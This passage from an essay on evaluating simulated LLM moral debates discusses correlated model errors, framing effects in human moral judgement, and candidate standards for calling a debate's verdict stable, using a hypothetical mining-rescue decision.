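| The same task, on the same examples | 6 leading and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Relating two sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The second row suggests that an extra model adds more when a leading model is paired with a small open one. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, so such a pair counts as about 1.87 independent models. But independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models.

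Majority votes can't correct shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

All of these tasks have an answer key, or at least a human majority that can serve as one. The mining case has neither, so an analyst can measure how often two models agree but not how often they are both wrong. The overlap may also be smaller on hard moral questions, since the models in Madur's experiment agreed at close to chance on the scenarios that divided them. A second model is therefore most useful when it disagrees. If it chooses rescue on the equal panel, the analyst knows that the verdict depends on the base model, whereas agreement could still reflect a shared bias.

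### How stable are people's moral judgements?

It would be odd to demand that simulated debates be far more stable than people's own moral judgements. Philosophers have argued about how stable those judgements are because of framing effects, in which a morally irrelevant change of wording or order alters a judgement. The standard example is describing the same outcome as lives saved or as lives lost.

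Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent confirmation. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that reliability depends on how often framing changes a judgement, and estimated from the experiments that about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. Estimates like this are rough. If 70% of one group approve of an act under one wording and 50% of another group approve under a second, at least 20% of people would change their minds, and more would if some changed in the opposite direction.

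*Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) pooled 109 articles. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. With an effect of 0.50, the average person given one wording is more favourable than 69% of people given the other; with 0.22, the figure is 59%, not far above the 50% expected with no effect.

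Expertise doesn't seem to reduce order effects much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second experiment, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues tested, or after an enforced delay for reflection. An analyst who asks philosophers to rate personas or speeches should therefore randomise the order for each rater.

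If a debate has a 90% survival rate, two verdicts drawn at random from its multiverse agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). This is close to Demaree-Cotton's figure, although the 82% reflects random sampling as well as wording and order. The comparison offers some reassurance to anyone who trusts human moral judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument would count equally against simulated debates and human judgement, and the remedy for both is to look for confirmation that doesn't share the weakness.

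### Four standards for the mining case

There seems to be no generally accepted threshold for calling the verdict of a simulated moral debate stable. The literature on multiverse analysis has no agreed threshold either. Steegen et al. decline to set one, Leamer's rule requires unanimity, and Simonsohn and colleagues test the whole specification curve against chance instead of requiring a fixed share of results to agree. An analyst therefore has to choose and defend a standard, preferably before running the debates.

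The table applies four candidates to the equal panel under both invented results from the off-topic text control. In one result the arguments add 34 points to prevention's share, and in the other they add 1. The 11-point gap between speaking orders counts as the largest nuisance effect.

| Standard | Arguments add 34 points | Arguments add 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate of at least 95% | Fails (90%) | Fails (90%) |
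| No nuisance setting shifts the rate by more than 10 points | Fails (11) | Fails (11) |
| Prevention still wins most debates in the worst order | Passes (83%) | Passes (83%) |
| Arguments have a larger effect than any nuisance setting | Passes (34 against 11) | Fails (1 against 11) |

**A fixed survival rate** is the easiest standard to state and to register in advance, and it lets readers compare debates. But the 95% figure has no special justification here. It comes from significance testing, where it limits false positives, and a survival rate doesn't limit them.

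A standard that requires a minimum rate of agreement across debates is easy to manipulate. An analyst can raise the rate by adding near-copies of a favourable wording or by enlarging the panel. If each agent independently votes for prevention 70% of the time, prevention wins 84% of debates with five agents and 95% with 15, even though no agent's opinion is more stable. A base model that votes for prevention regardless of the arguments would reach 100%.

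It makes sense to cap the effect of nuisance settings such as speaking order, since they shouldn't change the verdict. With a cap, the analyst can also see which setting to fix. But meeting the cap doesn't show that a verdict is dependable, because its survival rate could be 50% under every speaking order.

Chance can also produce gaps between orders. With 60 debates per order and a true rate of 90% for every order, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 8 points on average, and by more than 10 about a quarter of the time. This assumes that the three aggregation rules always agree. The mining panel's 11-point gap may therefore be mostly noise. Reducing the average chance gap to 2 points would take about 900 debates per order. The cap also misses settings that matter only in combination.

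Someone who can't say which setup is best may want a verdict that holds in every reasonable setup, including the worst. Adding near-copies of favourable wordings can raise the survival rate, but it doesn't affect this standard. The result does depend on which setups count as reasonable. Prevention passes with the equal panel even in its worst order, but if the contractualist-heavy panel is also reasonable, prevention fails with 40%.

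The worst of many results is usually an unlucky one. The equal panel has 48 combinations of wording, order and temperature. Even if prevention had a true win rate of 90% in every combination, rescue would have about a one in three chance of winning three or more of the five debates in at least one of them. The analyst should rerun the worst setups with new seeds and judge them on the new results alone.

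**Arguments versus nuisances.** Only the last standard separates the two cases, and in both the 95% interval for the effect of the arguments is far from 11 points. The earlier figures for persona wordings, which ranged from 65% to 85% across all three panels, suggest that wording could matter more than order. If wording shifted the equal panel by the same 20 points, the arguments' 34-point effect would still pass.

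A debate can fail this standard because its verdict was obvious from the start. If prevention already wins 89% of the time without any speeches, the debate can add at most 11 points, so it can't beat an 11-point nuisance effect however good the arguments are. Passing or failing therefore doesn't show whether the agents argued well. The largest nuisance effect also tends to grow as the analyst tests more settings, so thorough analysts face a stricter standard unless everyone tests a similar list.

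The fourth standard is the best test of whether the debate itself produced the verdict. It needs to be reported with a survival rate, because arguments that raise prevention from 20% to 54% also add 34 points but leave the verdict close to 50/50.

### Should a close question give a stable verdict?

One might object that this much stability is undesirable. If the reasons for rescue and prevention are almost evenly balanced, a good panel should be close to indifferent, and small changes should be enough to change its verdict. An analyst who requires 95% stability would then reject panels that weigh the case correctly and keep strongly biased ones.

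The objection is right that an unstable verdict doesn't show that the panel reasoned badly, but that doesn't make the verdict usable. If the reasons are evenly balanced, the region shouldn't cite one vote for prevention as though the debate had settled the matter. It can report that the panel was split and that small changes tipped the vote, which is a good result to report.

The analyst can also check whether the verdict changed with the speaking order because the question was close. If the agents' average credence in prevention moves from 0.52 to 0.48 when the order changes, their opinions have barely moved, and the verdict changed because it was close. If it moves from 0.9 to 0.1, the order is overriding the agents' own views of the case. The analyst can also give the same panel an easy question, such as whether to rescue the miner or repaint the company's offices. If that verdict changes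 with the speaking order, it suggests a fault in the setup. A stable verdict is weaker evidence that the setup is sound, because a strong preference can hide a large effect of order.

### What the stakes change

A student who only wants arguments from a simulated debate doesn't need it to meet any of these standards, but a region deciding whether to leave a man underground has reason to require several of them.

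A survival rate isn't a probability of being right, so it can't be compared directly with a threshold from decision theory. Suppose wrongly choosing prevention would be four times as bad as wrongly choosing rescue. The region should then choose prevention only if prevention is at least 80% likely to be right, because the expected losses are equal at 80% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The equal panel's 90% survival rate is above that threshold, but it doesn't show that prevention is at least 80% likely to be right.

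The region should rule out more rival explanations when the stakes are higher. For a low-stakes choice, new seeds and a few speaking orders may be enough. Before relying on the panel in the mining case, the region should at least require results from both framings of the question and from a second base model. It should also require that the arguments have a larger effect than the nuisance factors, and that a majority favors prevention under every seat allocation it considers reasonable. The last requirement already fails if the region considers the contractualist-heavy allocation reasonable.

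A verdict's failure to meet the standard doesn't favour either option. In many decisions the cautious response to an unreliable verdict is to wait, but here the miner dies if the region waits. So before the debates begin, the region should settle who will make the decision if the verdict fails, and by when.
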